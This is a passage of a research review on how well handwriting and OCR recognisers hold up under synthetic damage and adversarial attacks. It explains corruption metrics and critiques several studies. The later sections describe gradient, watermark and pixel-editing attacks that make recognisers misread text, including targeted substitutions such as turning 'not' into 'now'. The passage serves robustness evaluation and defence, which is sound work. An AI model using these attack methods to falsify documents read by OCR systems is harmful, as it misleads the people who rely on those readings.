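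The researchers took nine networks trained on photographs and trained them further on Tamil characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on undamaged characters, under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30, and averaged over all ten corruptions. The average is calculated from the published results for each corruption. The final two columns give mean corruption error (mCE), explained below, where lower is better.

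| Network | Undamaged | Gaussian noise | All corruptions | mCE | mCE, new writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.82 | 97.81 | 68.8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Swin | 97.57 | 97.57 | 67.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| EfficientNet | 97.77 | 84.69 | 68.6 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.33 | 94.71 | 65.5 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.00 | 96.44 | 60.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.74 | 94.91 | 62.7 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
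| RegNet | 97.73 | 68.35 | 59.2 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.27 | 11.16 | 55.6 | 1.55 | 2.15 |
| MnasNet | 97.11 | 0.66 | 48.6 | 1.85 | 2.65 |

All nine networks score between 95.7% and 97.8% on undamaged characters. Noise with a standard deviation of 30 typically changes a pixel's brightness by a few dozen of the 255 steps between black and white, so a dark stroke on light paper should still stand out. ConvNeXt loses almost no accuracy under this noise, whereas MnasNet falls to 0.66%, about chance for 156 characters. This difference can't be predicted from accuracy on undamaged characters, where MnasNet scores slightly higher than VGG16-BN, which loses little accuracy under the noise.

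MnasNet is weak against some kinds of damage, but it handles Gaussian blur better than VGG16-BN. Averaged over the five blur levels, MnasNet recognizes 41.2% of characters correctly, compared with 22.9% for VGG16-BN.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's error by that of a reference model. Let E(m, c, s) be the error of model m under corruption c at severity s, and let r be the reference model. The corruption error, CE, is

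CE(m, c) = [E(m, c, 1) + … + E(m, c, 5)] / [E(r, c, 1) + … + E(r, c, 5)]

and the mCE is the average of CE(m, c) over all the corruptions. The reference model always has an mCE of 1. Some studies multiply the figure by 100.

In uTHCD-C the reference is VGG16-BN. Over the five levels of Gaussian noise, MnasNet's error averages 99.2% and the reference's 13.9%, so

CE(MnasNet, Gaussian noise) = 99.2 / 13.9 ≈ 7.1

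The mCE is an average over ten corruptions, so this corruption adds about 0.7 to MnasNet's score of 1.85. Shot noise, which produces a similar graininess, adds another 0.3. On the other eight corruptions, MnasNet's ratios average 0.97, slightly better than the reference. Its high mCE therefore comes mostly from a weakness to fine-grained noise, which is counted twice in the average.

ConvNeXt has the best mCE only because of the same two corruptions, Gaussian and shot noise. Without them, it would score about 0.89 and EfficientNet about 0.70. ConvNeXt reads 61.5% of low-contrast characters correctly, compared with 77.2% for the reference and 96.8% for EfficientNet. EfficientNet is therefore the better choice for faded but otherwise clean pages, despite its worse mCE.

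Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an older network, as their reference for photographs, and wrote that any baseline would do, even one that gets everything wrong. With such a baseline, mCE would be the average error. This would change the results on the Tamil characters, putting ConvNeXt and EfficientNet almost level, at 31.2% and 31.5% error, and moving SqueezeNet ahead of VGG16-BN.

SqueezeNet falls behind when VGG16-BN is the reference because a ratio heavily weights small differences on easy corruptions. Under stroke thinning, SqueezeNet misreads 6.4% of characters and VGG16-BN 4.2%, a ratio of 1.5. Under Gaussian blur, SqueezeNet's error is 21 points lower than VGG16-BN's, a ratio of 0.73. Because the mCE averages these ratios, SqueezeNet's 2-point loss on thinning outweighs its 21-point gain on blur.

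Corruption error can also depend on whether the model was trained on the test writers' handwriting. The main results come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the same people's writing can appear in both training and test sets. Preethi and colleagues also held out 226 of the 753 writers, and repeated this with three different selections. EfficientNet's mCE rose from 0.88 on a split of the same proportions with shared writers to 1.14 on held-out writers. MnasNet's rose from 2.08 to 2.65, and ConvNeXt's stayed at 0.81. MnasNet's rise is uncertain because its score varied widely between the three selections.

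VGG16-BN, the reference network, was also tested on handwriting from new writers. EfficientNet's higher mCE means its error grew relative to VGG16-BN's, but mCE doesn't measure how many more characters either network misread.

### Relative mCE

A model that starts with more errors will usually have a higher mCE, even if damage adds few errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore proposed a second measure, relative mCE, which subtracts the error on undamaged images first:

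relative CE(m, c) = [the sum over s of E(m, c, s) − E(m, undamaged)] / [the sum over s of E(r, c, s) − E(r, undamaged)]

Relative mCE is the average over corruptions. It can worsen even when mCE improves. On photographs, mCE improved from AlexNet to the later ResNet networks, but relative mCE worsened, which suggests that robustness declined.

MNIST-C has only one severity, so each sum has a single term. For the adversarially trained network in the first table, with Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network as the reference, brightness gives

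(98.45 − 10.36) / (99.22 − 97.32) = 88.09 / 1.90 ≈ 46.4

The network's relative mCE is 5.79, or 579% in Mu and Gilmer's notation. Brightness accounts for 3.1 of that (46.4/15), just over half. Without brightness, the score would be 2.9. The brightness ratio is so large partly because the reference lost only 1.9 points. Rusak and colleagues' ordinary network lost about 11 points to brightness, and using it as the reference would reduce the ratio from 46 to about 8.

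A model can also get a good relative mCE because it is inaccurate on undamaged images. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) tests a digit classifier that matches a coarse code for each image against a stored template for each digit. Its relative mCE is 34.1%, far better than the 99.9% of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. But it misreads 11.7% of undamaged digits, compared with 0.9% for ResNet-18.

As a rough calculation, suppose some damage raises the reference's error by d percentage points, and each classifier's error rises by d times its average ratio. Zhang's classifier then has an error of about 11.7 + 0.34d per cent, and ResNet-18 has an error of about 0.9 + d per cent. The two are equal when d is about 16. When d is smaller, ResNet-18 misreads fewer digits despite its worse score.

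Relative CE can be negative. Zhang's classifier scored −15% for JPEG compression because it read the compressed digits slightly better than the originals. Zhang suggests that compression may have smoothed away distracting detail.

The test Zhang calls MNIST-C applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to MNIST at five severities. Mu and Gilmer's test has the same name and also covers 15 corruptions, but the two sets share only six, and translation is not one of them. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable.

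### Faults in the design of the Tamil test

Some severity levels in uTHCD-C add little or no damage. Levels 4 and 5 of stroke thinning produce identical images because they use the same setting. The scaling corruption resizes each image to a set size and then back to 64 by 64 pixels. At the two mildest levels, the set size is 128 or 64 pixels, so the image loses hardly any detail. Preethi and colleagues acknowledge both points. An average over all five levels therefore counts one thinning setting twice and includes two nearly undamaged sets of images for scaling.

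Stroke thinning also barely meets Mu and Gilmer's first criterion. Accuracy on thinned characters is between 93.6% and 97.0%, within about two points of accuracy on undamaged characters. The mildest setting redraws each stroke nine pixels wide in a 64-pixel image, which may be thicker than the original. These results do not show that the networks can cope with faint or broken pen strokes.

Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, has the opposite problem. The networks' average accuracy over its five levels ranges from 5.7% to 22.9%. Eight of the nine score below 20%, so none of those eight can have read most characters correctly at more than one level. Because the reference fails as well, every network's ratio lies between 0.87 and 1.06. Impulse noise therefore makes up a tenth of the mCE but does little to distinguish the networks. Milder levels would be more informative.

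Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether such failures come from the networks or from illegible images. Mu and Gilmer checked that damaged digits were legible by looking at them, and Preethi and colleagues report no scores for human readers. Their strongest blur may well remove the small loops and hooks that distinguish some Tamil characters, in which case no reader could do well. Fluent readers could classify a few hundred characters at each level of damage, and researchers could then drop the levels at which those readers fail or report them separately.

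Another doubt is that Preethi and colleagues randomly flipped some of the training images horizontally. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow mirroring, which suits photographs of objects such as dogs, but mirroring a letter often produces a shape that isn't a letter. For this reason Thapa and Karki (2026), in *Barnamala*, left flips out when they trained networks on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. When they combined a network's outputs for each test letter and its mirror image, the two worst-affected networks made 88 and 102 errors. Without mirroring, their networks had made about 30 to 40.

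All nine Tamil networks were trained with the same flips, and their accuracy on undamaged characters is high, so the flips probably did limited harm. But they may have affected some networks more than others, and the ranking might change without them.

### Damaged words and lines

Fewer studies have damaged longer pieces of handwriting. Nuriel and colleagues tested three recognisers on single words from IAM. They hid small areas, dropped pixels, added noise, and applied slight stretching and motion blur, and they say people can still read the damaged words. The recognisers read 80.6% to 85.7% of the undamaged words correctly, and the damage lowered their accuracy by 31 to 40 percentage points.

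Two of the recognisers shared a design but had different decoders. On damaged images, whole-word accuracy fell from 80.6% to 40.4% with a CTC decoder and from 82.7% to 46.2% with an attention decoder, which is autoregressive. This reverses the pattern in the cross-dataset tests, where CTC recognisers had the lower character error. The reversal makes sense, because damage leaves the language unchanged, so an autoregressive decoder can use what it has learned about English to guess a hidden letter. However, the two drops differ by only about four points, and whole-word accuracy also favoured autoregressive decoders more than character error did in the cross-dataset tests.

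In *Is it an i or an l*, Tula, Paul and colleagues (2023) corrupted images of whole lines from five handwriting datasets, including IAM. They followed ImageNet-C and imitated the damage that scanning or photographing a page can cause.

The method aims to repair a recogniser using only the page it is reading. The recogniser combines a CTC model with a separate language model. The method treats the language model's corrected output as the true text and trains the CTC model on it for a few rounds, starting with the lines whose output changes least when the image changes slightly. This lowered the character error rate by up to 8 points across the experiments.

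Averages are less reliable for lines than for single characters because character error rate has no upper limit. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) reports an extreme case with typeset text. Under blur, DeepSeek-OCR had an overall character error rate of 111.8% but a median of only 1.5% across samples, because it read most samples almost perfectly and produced long stretches of wrong text for a few. The study recommends reporting the median and the share of samples with an error rate above 50% alongside the mean. These measures would also help with handwriting, since a recogniser that fails completely on a few lines needs a different remedy from one that makes a few mistakes on every line.

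### Whether synthetic damage predicts natural damage

Real pages fade, stain and wrinkle, and ink shows through from the other side. A corruption test helps an archive choose a recogniser only if recognisers rank similarly on synthetic damage and on such pages. Most of the direct evidence on whether they do comes from photographs.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups according to whether training on one made a network robust to another. They measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they were in the same group and 0.10 if they were in different groups, so a network's resistance to blur, for example, is a poor predictor of its resistance to colour changes.

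Next they built thousands of small tests from these corruptions and compared the networks' losses on them with their losses on five sets of unusual real images, such as sketches and objects at odd angles. Tests with six corruptions from only two groups had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with the losses on the real sets. The correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.76 with one corruption from each of the six groups, and to between 0.71 and 0.80 with three from each. Tests on synthetic damage can therefore help predict how networks handle unusual real images, especially when the damage is varied and balanced. By this standard uTHCD-C is unbalanced, because three of its ten corruptions are kinds of noise and two are kinds of blur.

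*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that resistance to blur and brightness changes predicted resistance to natural changes better than resistance to some other corruptions did. Thapa and Karki's handwriting results fit this pattern. They compared their own small network with MallaNet, a larger one they rebuilt from its published description. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

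| Test | Thapa and Karki's network | MallaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged characters | 99.75 | 99.71 |
| Noise | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| Blur | 97.0 | 37.6 |
| Low contrast | 75.5 | 11.5 |
| Nepali characters from another dataset | 78.92 | 23.99 |
| Digits from another dataset | 79.31 | 72.60 |

Thapa and Karki's network and MallaNet perform equally well on undamaged characters, but Thapa and Karki's is much better on blurred and low-contrast ones and does better on both new datasets. Testing with noise alone would have wrongly favored MallaNet. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the link between the corruption results and the new-dataset results may come partly from image preparation. Thapa and Karki enlarged the Nepali images from 28 to 32 pixels, which blurs them slightly, and MallaNet is very sensitive to blur.

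*Generation of Learning Samples for Historical Handwriting Recognition Using Image Degradation*, an earlier study on training, gives indirect support. It added artificially damaged lines to the training data of an older type of recogniser and reported significantly better accuracy on historical handwriting. The artificial damage must have resembled the real pages in some way, or at least have made the recogniser less dependent on clean images.

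Error rates measured on synthetic images can greatly understate the error on real documents. *From Zero to OCR* (2026) describes a system for printed Kashmiri that was trained on synthetic images. Its character error rate was 10.0% on synthetic pages, 18.45% on pages from a typeset book and 49.8% on degraded historical documents. The historical documents may also differ in typeface and layout, so damage may not explain the whole gap.

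Preethi and colleagues leave the comparison between synthetic and natural damage in Tamil handwriting to future work. The comparison would be easy for blur and poor lighting. A tester could photograph the same handwritten sheets in focus and out of focus, in good light and bad, and check whether the recognisers rank in the same order as under digital blur and contrast loss. Age is harder to reproduce. The nearest substitute would be a single volume in one clerk's hand, with clean and stained pages on similar subjects. The tester could then compare a recogniser's extra error on the stained pages with its extra error when a program adds stains to the clean ones.

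## Adversarial tests on images of handwriting

An adversarial test, unlike a corruption test, searches for a change to each image that makes one particular recogniser misread it while a person still reads it correctly. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. If the change had no limit, the search could always succeed by drawing a different letter. An accuracy figure from such a test therefore means little unless the tester states the rules of the search.

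### The rules of the search

The threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can do. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters. A black-box attack works without them, in some cases by sending the model many versions of an image and observing how its output changes. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the altered images without querying the target, using a different model called the surrogate, and then tries them on the target.

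The perturbation budget limits how much the altered image may differ from the original. Testers usually measure the difference as the largest change to any single pixel (L∞), the square root of the summed squared changes (L2), or the number of pixels changed (L0). All three only roughly track how visible the changes are, and they work worse on writing than on photographs because faint speckle that would disappear in a picture of grass stands out on blank paper.

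An attack that changes fewer pixels can be more visible. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) studied images in which every pixel is either black or white, so an attack can only flip pixels. Their first method flipped few pixels, but these stood out as isolated specks. When they allowed flips only along the edges of strokes, the attack needed more flips but was much harder to notice.

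The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. For example, making a model misread "not" in any way is easier than making it read "not" as "now".

Accuracy on attacked images doesn't separate the errors the attack caused from those the model would have made anyway. Many studies therefore report the attack success rate, the share of correctly read images that the model misreads after the attack. If accuracy falls from 95% to 19% and the attack corrects no earlier errors, the success rate is 1 − 19/95, or 80%.

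Finally, researchers have to check that people can still read the altered images. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) did this in *When Vision Fails* for a related attack that adds small accent-like marks to digital text. They ran a user study to confirm that the marks did not affect human comprehension.

### One-step and iterative gradient attacks

The best-known white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower it. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

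x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer and ε is the budget. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number per pixel, which shows how the loss would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each number, brightening the pixel by ε if the sign is positive and darkening it by ε if it is negative.

FGSM works because many small changes add up. Suppose for simplicity that an image has 32 by 32 pixels and that the loss is equally sensitive to all 1,024 of them, with a gradient of size g at each. FGSM raises the loss by about 1,024 × εg. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical effect would be √1,024 × εg, or 32εg. FGSM thus has about 32 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

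This calculation treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels, which is accurate only for very small changes. The iterative version therefore takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y)))

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, the same limit as in FGSM, but the attack can change direction between steps. Researchers call this attack the basic iterative method or, in a closely related form, projected gradient descent (PGD).

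*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) compares one-step and iterative attacks on pen trajectories of digits. With the same budget, the one-step attack lowered a network's accuracy from 98.9% to 73.8%, and 600 small steps lowered it to 10.9%. The extra steps made far less difference when the researchers tried the same altered digits on a network of a different design, which read 95.6% of the one-step examples correctly and 93.9% of the iterative ones.

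### Five attacks on Arabic letters

In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* (2026), El Khayati, Semma and colleagues tested four small convolutional networks built for phones and similar devices. They used two datasets of isolated letters. AHCD has 3,360 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, and IFHCDB is a Farsi collection from which they kept only the characters that Arabic also uses.

They describe all five of their attacks as black-box:

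- Gaussian noise adds random values to the pixels.
- Square adds square patches and uses the network's outputs to guide the search.
- Pixle rearranges pixels within the image, also guided by the outputs.
- FGSM and PGD are transfer attacks, built against a fifth network, EfficientNet.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Noise | Square | Pixle | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
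| IFHCDB, MobileNet | 98.08 | 28.17 | 23.85 | 0.02 | 85.10 | 85.21 |
| IFHCDB, SqueezeNet | 95.01 | 46.27 | 41.81 | 0.00 | 58.09 | 58.83 |
| IFHCDB, ShuffleNet | 97.82 | 28.99 | 24.88 | 0.00 | 10.93 | 10.92 |
| IFHCDB, MnasNet | 91.97 | 24.70 | 9.60 | 5.42 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| AHCD, MobileNet | 94.91 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0.21 | 50.19 | 50.01 |
| AHCD, SqueezeNet | 95.00 | 7.65 | 5.69 | 84.13 | 65.73 | 65.73 |
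| AHCD, ShuffleNet | 95.15 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.51 | 17.80 | 17.80 |
| AHCD, MnasNet | 86.13 | 9.05 | 2.80 | 0.06 | 19.62 | 19.83 |

El Khayati and colleagues conclude that small networks are highly vulnerable and that the altered letters are almost imperceptible to the human eye. The falls in accuracy are large, but the researchers give no noise strength or perturbation budget for any attack and report no test with human readers. It is therefore unclear how many of the altered images are adversarial examples and how many are simply illegible. The conclusion about small networks also lacks a comparison, because the researchers attacked no large ones.

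Checking altered images with human readers is especially important for Arabic, because some letters differ only in their dots. Ba, ta and tha share one basic shape, but ba has one dot below it, ta has two above and tha has three above. In an image 32 pixels wide, a dot may cover only a few pixels, so an attack that moves pixels could add or remove a dot, and a person would then read a different letter too. Pixle's success rates of over 99% may include such cases.

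### Accuracy at chance level

AHCD has 120 test images of each of the 28 Arabic letters. A network that gave the same answer for every image would get 120 of the 3,360 right, or 3.57%, which is ShuffleNet's accuracy under Gaussian noise. Three other results in the table are 3.54%, or 119 images right. Most likely, each of these networks gave a single letter as its answer for almost every image. Counting each network's answers by letter would show whether this is the case.

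An attack that successfully searches for misreadings should push accuracy well below chance, because it needs to find only one wrong answer per image. The Pixle attack did this, leaving MnasNet with two correct answers out of 3,360. The Square attack left two networks at 3.54% accuracy, so it was no more effective than random noise. These networks had apparently stopped responding to the letter, so no careful search was needed to make them fail.

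One possible reason is that the changes were too large. If a budget lets every pixel change by half the range from black to white, an attacker can turn all the images the same grey, and no person or model could then beat chance. But chance-level accuracy does not prove that the letters were illegible. In the Tamil corruption test, MnasNet fell to chance under noise that should have left dark strokes visible, and the Arabic networks may have the same weakness.

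Gaussian noise is a corruption rather than an adversarial attack, because it involves no search, but it is a useful baseline. On IFHCDB, Square lowered the accuracy of three of the four networks by only four or five points more than random noise did. A change chosen by search should do far more harm than a random one of the same size, so either Square was allowed smaller changes or its search added little.

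On IFHCDB, the transfer attacks lowered ShuffleNet's accuracy to about 11% and MnasNet's to about 4%. The Square attack left them at 24.88% and 9.60%, even though it could observe the target's outputs. An attacker with more information should do at least as well under the same limits, so the transfer attacks may have had a larger budget, or Square may have stopped too early.

By contrast, SqueezeNet's accuracy under Pixle on AHCD was unexpectedly high, at 84.13%. El Khayati and colleagues suggest that the network may generalise better on simpler or cleaner data. Yet Pixle reduced its accuracy to 0% on IFHCDB, and Square reduced it to 5.69% on AHCD. A technical failure in Pixle's search would also explain the result. Repeating Pixle with more attempts per image would show whether SqueezeNet resists it.

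### When one step does as well as many

The two transfer attacks produced nearly identical results, differing by at most 0.74 percentage points across the eight pairs of figures. PGD was the stronger attack in only two pairs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that iterative attacks do better than one-step attacks, because iterative attacks are more powerful.

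That advice applies most directly to the model on which the attacker calculates the gradients. In a transfer attack, extra steps may only fit the altered image more closely to the quirks of that surrogate model. Tamura and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD sometimes differed by less than one point on unseen networks. In other cases they differed by more than six points, and PGD was not always the stronger attack. Close results on one network would therefore not be surprising, but eight close pairs on networks with accuracies from 4% to 85% need an explanation.

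The two attacks may have produced almost the same images, which would happen if PGD took very few steps or if its first step used the whole budget. Or the images may have differed, but the target networks reacted only to the presence of fine-grained noise, whatever its pattern. The ranking fits the second explanation, since ShuffleNet and MnasNet lost the most accuracy and were also weak against noise in the Tamil test.

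Two measurements would help to separate these explanations. The first is EfficientNet's own accuracy under each attack, which El Khayati and colleagues do not report. If PGD is no stronger than FGSM even against EfficientNet, PGD probably isn't working properly. The second is the target networks' accuracy when every pixel moves by the same amount as in FGSM but in a random direction. If accuracy falls as much as it does under FGSM, the gradients from EfficientNet contributed nothing, and the experiment is another corruption test.

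The study is therefore good evidence that these four networks fail on some kind of altered image, but it can't show how small a change is enough to make them fail.

### Why lines are a different problem

An untargeted attack is easier on a line than on a single character, because one wrong character anywhere in the line counts as an error. A targeted attack is harder on a line, because the attacker has to make the recogniser replace one word with a chosen word and still read every other character correctly.

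A change in one part of a line can also alter how the model reads other parts, because the LSTM layers of a CTC recogniser pass information along the line and an autoregressive decoder predicts each character partly from its earlier output.

Most line attacks use the recogniser's own training loss. For a CTC model, this is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, looked for the altered image x′ that minimises

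c · (−log P(t′ | x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where t′ is the text they wanted the recogniser to produce. The first term falls as that text becomes more probable. The second is the squared L2 distance from the original image, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

The FGSM attack needs only a loss with a gradient, so it can be used on sequence models. Xu (2020) therefore makes too strong a claim in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, which argues that popular attacks such as FGSM, designed for single labels, cannot be used on these models. Later researchers applied FGSM to a line recogniser by adding up the losses of the individual output symbols. Xu's argument holds better for attacks whose loss function is built around one label, since they need a new one for sequences.

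### Printed text, 2018 to 2020

The first attacks on line recognisers used printed text. Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source system with a CTC recogniser. They rendered words in 16 fonts and tried to make Tesseract read each one as its opposite, such as "hire" as "fire". The attack was white-box and targeted. It succeeded for 93% of the words on average, with rates ranging from 79% in Courier to 97% in the font where it worked best.

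An altered word that fooled Tesseract in one document did not necessarily fool it in another, because the surrounding words changed how Tesseract read it. The altered images also failed to fool an older version of Tesseract and another recogniser, OCRopus, which first converts each page to pure black and white and so removes almost all of the alteration.

Printing and rescanning also made the attack harder. The researchers altered one word in a way that survived the process, but the change was about five times larger than in their digital examples, and the noise was obvious. Most changes large enough to survive scanning made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy.

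Two later studies tried to make large changes look natural by hiding them in a watermark. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, attacked a recogniser of printed Chinese on 158 sentences. They let each pixel change by up to a fifth of the range from black to white. An iterative attack on the whole image made the recogniser output the attackers' chosen text for 92.4% of the sentences. The success rate fell to 60.8% when they restricted the changes to a watermark and to 87.3% when they restricted them to the edges of the characters.

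They then gave the same images to Tesseract, without adapting them. Tesseract misread 88.0% of the sentences with the altered watermark, but produced the attacker's chosen text for 19.0%. Images made to attack one recogniser can thus cause errors in another much more often than they produce the chosen text.

As a control, Chen and Xu also tested an ordinary watermark with no adversarial change. The attacked recogniser misread 37.9% of these sentences, and Tesseract misread 17.1%. The watermark alone could therefore have caused many of the attacked recogniser's errors, but the adversarial changes clearly added many errors for Tesseract.

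*FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) attacked a recogniser of printed English. A plain watermark, used as a control, lowered its accuracy from 100% to 77% in the least affected font and to 7% in Courier. Causing some error therefore did not require an adversarial search. The search was useful for targeted attacks, where it produced the chosen text every time.

Chen and colleagues also showed that a line recogniser can misread a letter whose own pixels are unchanged. They moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the letter they wanted to replace. The attack still succeeded for 36% to 45% of the words in four fonts and 83% in Courier, though it needed a much larger change.

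### Handwritten lines

Research on handwritten lines is much scarcer. Tamura and colleagues cite several studies that found such attacks effective, including a 2025 evaluation of a Vietnamese handwriting recognition system by Huynh, Phan and colleagues. Beerens and Higham (2023) give the most detailed results for English in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked the smallest version of TrOCR, an autoregressive Transformer, on 1,861 test images from IAM.

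They set the budget relative to the image:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = ε · ‖x‖₂

An ε of 0.01 means the change is 1% as large as the image, measured by L2. At or below that size, white-box untargeted attacks raised the mean character error rate (CER) above 100%. In one example, an ε of 0.001 turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau". At 0.01, the output words were somewhat related to one another but no longer matched the line.

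Extra characters push the CER this high, which makes it hard to interpret. When Beerens and Higham increased ε to 0.1 in the same example, TrOCR repeated a short meaningless pattern, and the CER fell because the output was shorter, though no more useful. The share of lines read correctly, or the median CER, would show the harm more clearly.

Controlling the output was much harder. In the targeted test, the attacker picked one output token (a word or part of a word) and tried to replace it with TrOCR's tenth most likely alternative while leaving the rest unchanged. The best attack succeeded on 25.7% of the images, and FGSM on 8.5%. The successful changes had an ε of about 0.003. The difficulty depends on the target, so a replacement that looked more like the original token might have worked more often. In another example, handwritten by Beerens, the attack changed "not" to "now", which reversed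 the meaning of the sentence.

Beerens and Higham judged the changes invisible by looking at them, without a reader study. This is plausible because ε is small. On a mostly white image, an ε of 0.01 means an average change of roughly 2.5 of the 255 steps between black and white, and an ε of 0.003 means less than one step.

Saving an altered image in an ordinary file would erase any change of less than half a step, because the file stores only whole steps. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so below an ε of about 0.002 saving would erase the whole attack. The other attacks may concentrate their changes on fewer pixels and lose less. Beerens and Higham also did not force every altered pixel to stay between black and white, so some changes may have made blank paper brighter than white, which a file cannot store. They do not report error rates after saving and reloading the images,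 so the results establish how sensitive TrOCR's calculations are but not how well the attacks would work on saved images.

### Defences

One defence is to process each image before recognition to try to remove the adversarial change. Chen and Xu tested several such steps on their Chinese sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which the recogniser produced the attacker's chosen text, and the percentage for which its output contained any error.

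| Processing | Whole-image attack: chosen text | Whole-image attack: any error | Edge attack: chosen text | Edge attack: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Average blur | 44.3 | 62.7 | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 51.3 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 38.6 | 69.0 | 56.3 | 63.9 |
| Median blur | 2.5 | 99.4 | 2.5 | 96.8 |
| Black and white specks | 4.4 | 99.4 | 3.8 | 98.7 |

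Median blur was the best defence at stopping the recogniser from outputting the attacker's chosen text, but it damaged the characters so badly that the recogniser misread almost every sentence. Average blur and Gaussian blur were more useful, but the recogniser still made errors in at least 55% of the attacked sentences.

Chen and Xu do not report how these steps affect clean sentences. The recogniser was 98.3% accurate on ordinary validation images. If blurring lowered that by several points, it could cause more errors than it prevents in a system that is rarely attacked.

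These attacks were also not adapted to the defences. An attacker who expected a blur could search for a change that still works after blurring. Song and Shmatikov similarly allowed for changes of scale when they made the image that survived printing. In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to attack a defence with full knowledge of how it works. Beerens and Higham cite Carlini's observation that other researchers have quickly broken most defences published at leading conferences.

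Converting images to black and white stops one type of attack but does not make a classifier robust in general. It made OCRopus immune to Song and Shmatikov's images because their attack relied on slight changes of grey. However, Balkanski and colleagues designed an attack for models that accept only black and white pixels, and they found that classifiers trained on MNIST and EMNIST were highly vulnerable to a small number of flipped pixels.

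Another approach is adversarial training. *Adversarial Attack and Defence on Handwritten Chinese Character Recognition* (2022) applied it to Chinese characters, using PGD to create the altered training images. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on ordinary images. One adversarially trained network in Mu and Gilmer's test misclassified about twice as many undamaged digits as the ordinary network, though the two may also have differed in design.

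Song and Shmatikov point out that adversarial training is harder for lines of text because the output can be any string of characters, and no training set can cover every substitution an attacker might want. They also considered checking whether the recognised text makes sense. A language model might flag an odd word, but it may miss a changed date or house number, since one is usually as plausible as another.

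## Adversarial tests on pen trajectories

An attack on an image of a letter can spread faint changes across all the pixels, most of which show blank paper. A pen trajectory has no such background, so changing any coordinate moves the ink. Tamura and colleagues therefore consider image-style attacks a poor fit for pen data, and in July 2026 they proposed an attack that changes the timing of the points instead.

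### Why small changes are visible

Tamura and colleagues attacked single-character recognisers. They reduced each Unipen character to 50 points, with coordinates from −1 to 1. Most of their image-style attacks could move every coordinate by up to 0.1, or 5% of that range. Shifts of that size can ruin a pen stroke, whereas a 5% change in the brightness of a white pixel would be barely visible.

In a straight vertical stroke from the top of the box to the bottom, the 50 points lie about 0.04 apart. If an attack shifts the points alternately 0.1 to the left and 0.1 to the right, the pen moves 0.2 sideways for every 0.04 it advances, and the stroke becomes a dense zigzag. Real attacks rarely alternate so regularly, but the direction of the shifts does vary along the stroke, and the published examples look jittery. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) likewise point to the high visual sensitivity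 of time series (measurements taken in sequence).

A much smaller budget would hide the jitter but also weaken the attack, because 50 points have only 100 coordinates to change. By the calculation used earlier for images, a coordinated change to 100 numbers does about 10 times as much harm as a random one, compared with 32 times for an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

Attacks on other time series still mostly add noise. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate an attack in a single pass, but the basic version of their method changes every value by the maximum amount allowed. They did not test it on handwriting.

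### Editing the timing

The method of Tamura and colleagues, which they call adversarial iterative temporal editing, inserts and deletes points:

1. It estimates how strongly each point supports the correct answer, using the gradients and outputs of one of the model's internal layers.
2. It finds the pair of neighbouring points with the lowest average support and inserts a new point halfway between them.
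3. It deletes the point with the highest support, but never the first or last point of the character.
4. It repeats these steps until the model misreads the character or the number of rounds reaches a cap.

The edited trajectory has the same number of points as the original, but it looks as if the writer had hurried through the part that identifies the character and slowed down elsewhere.

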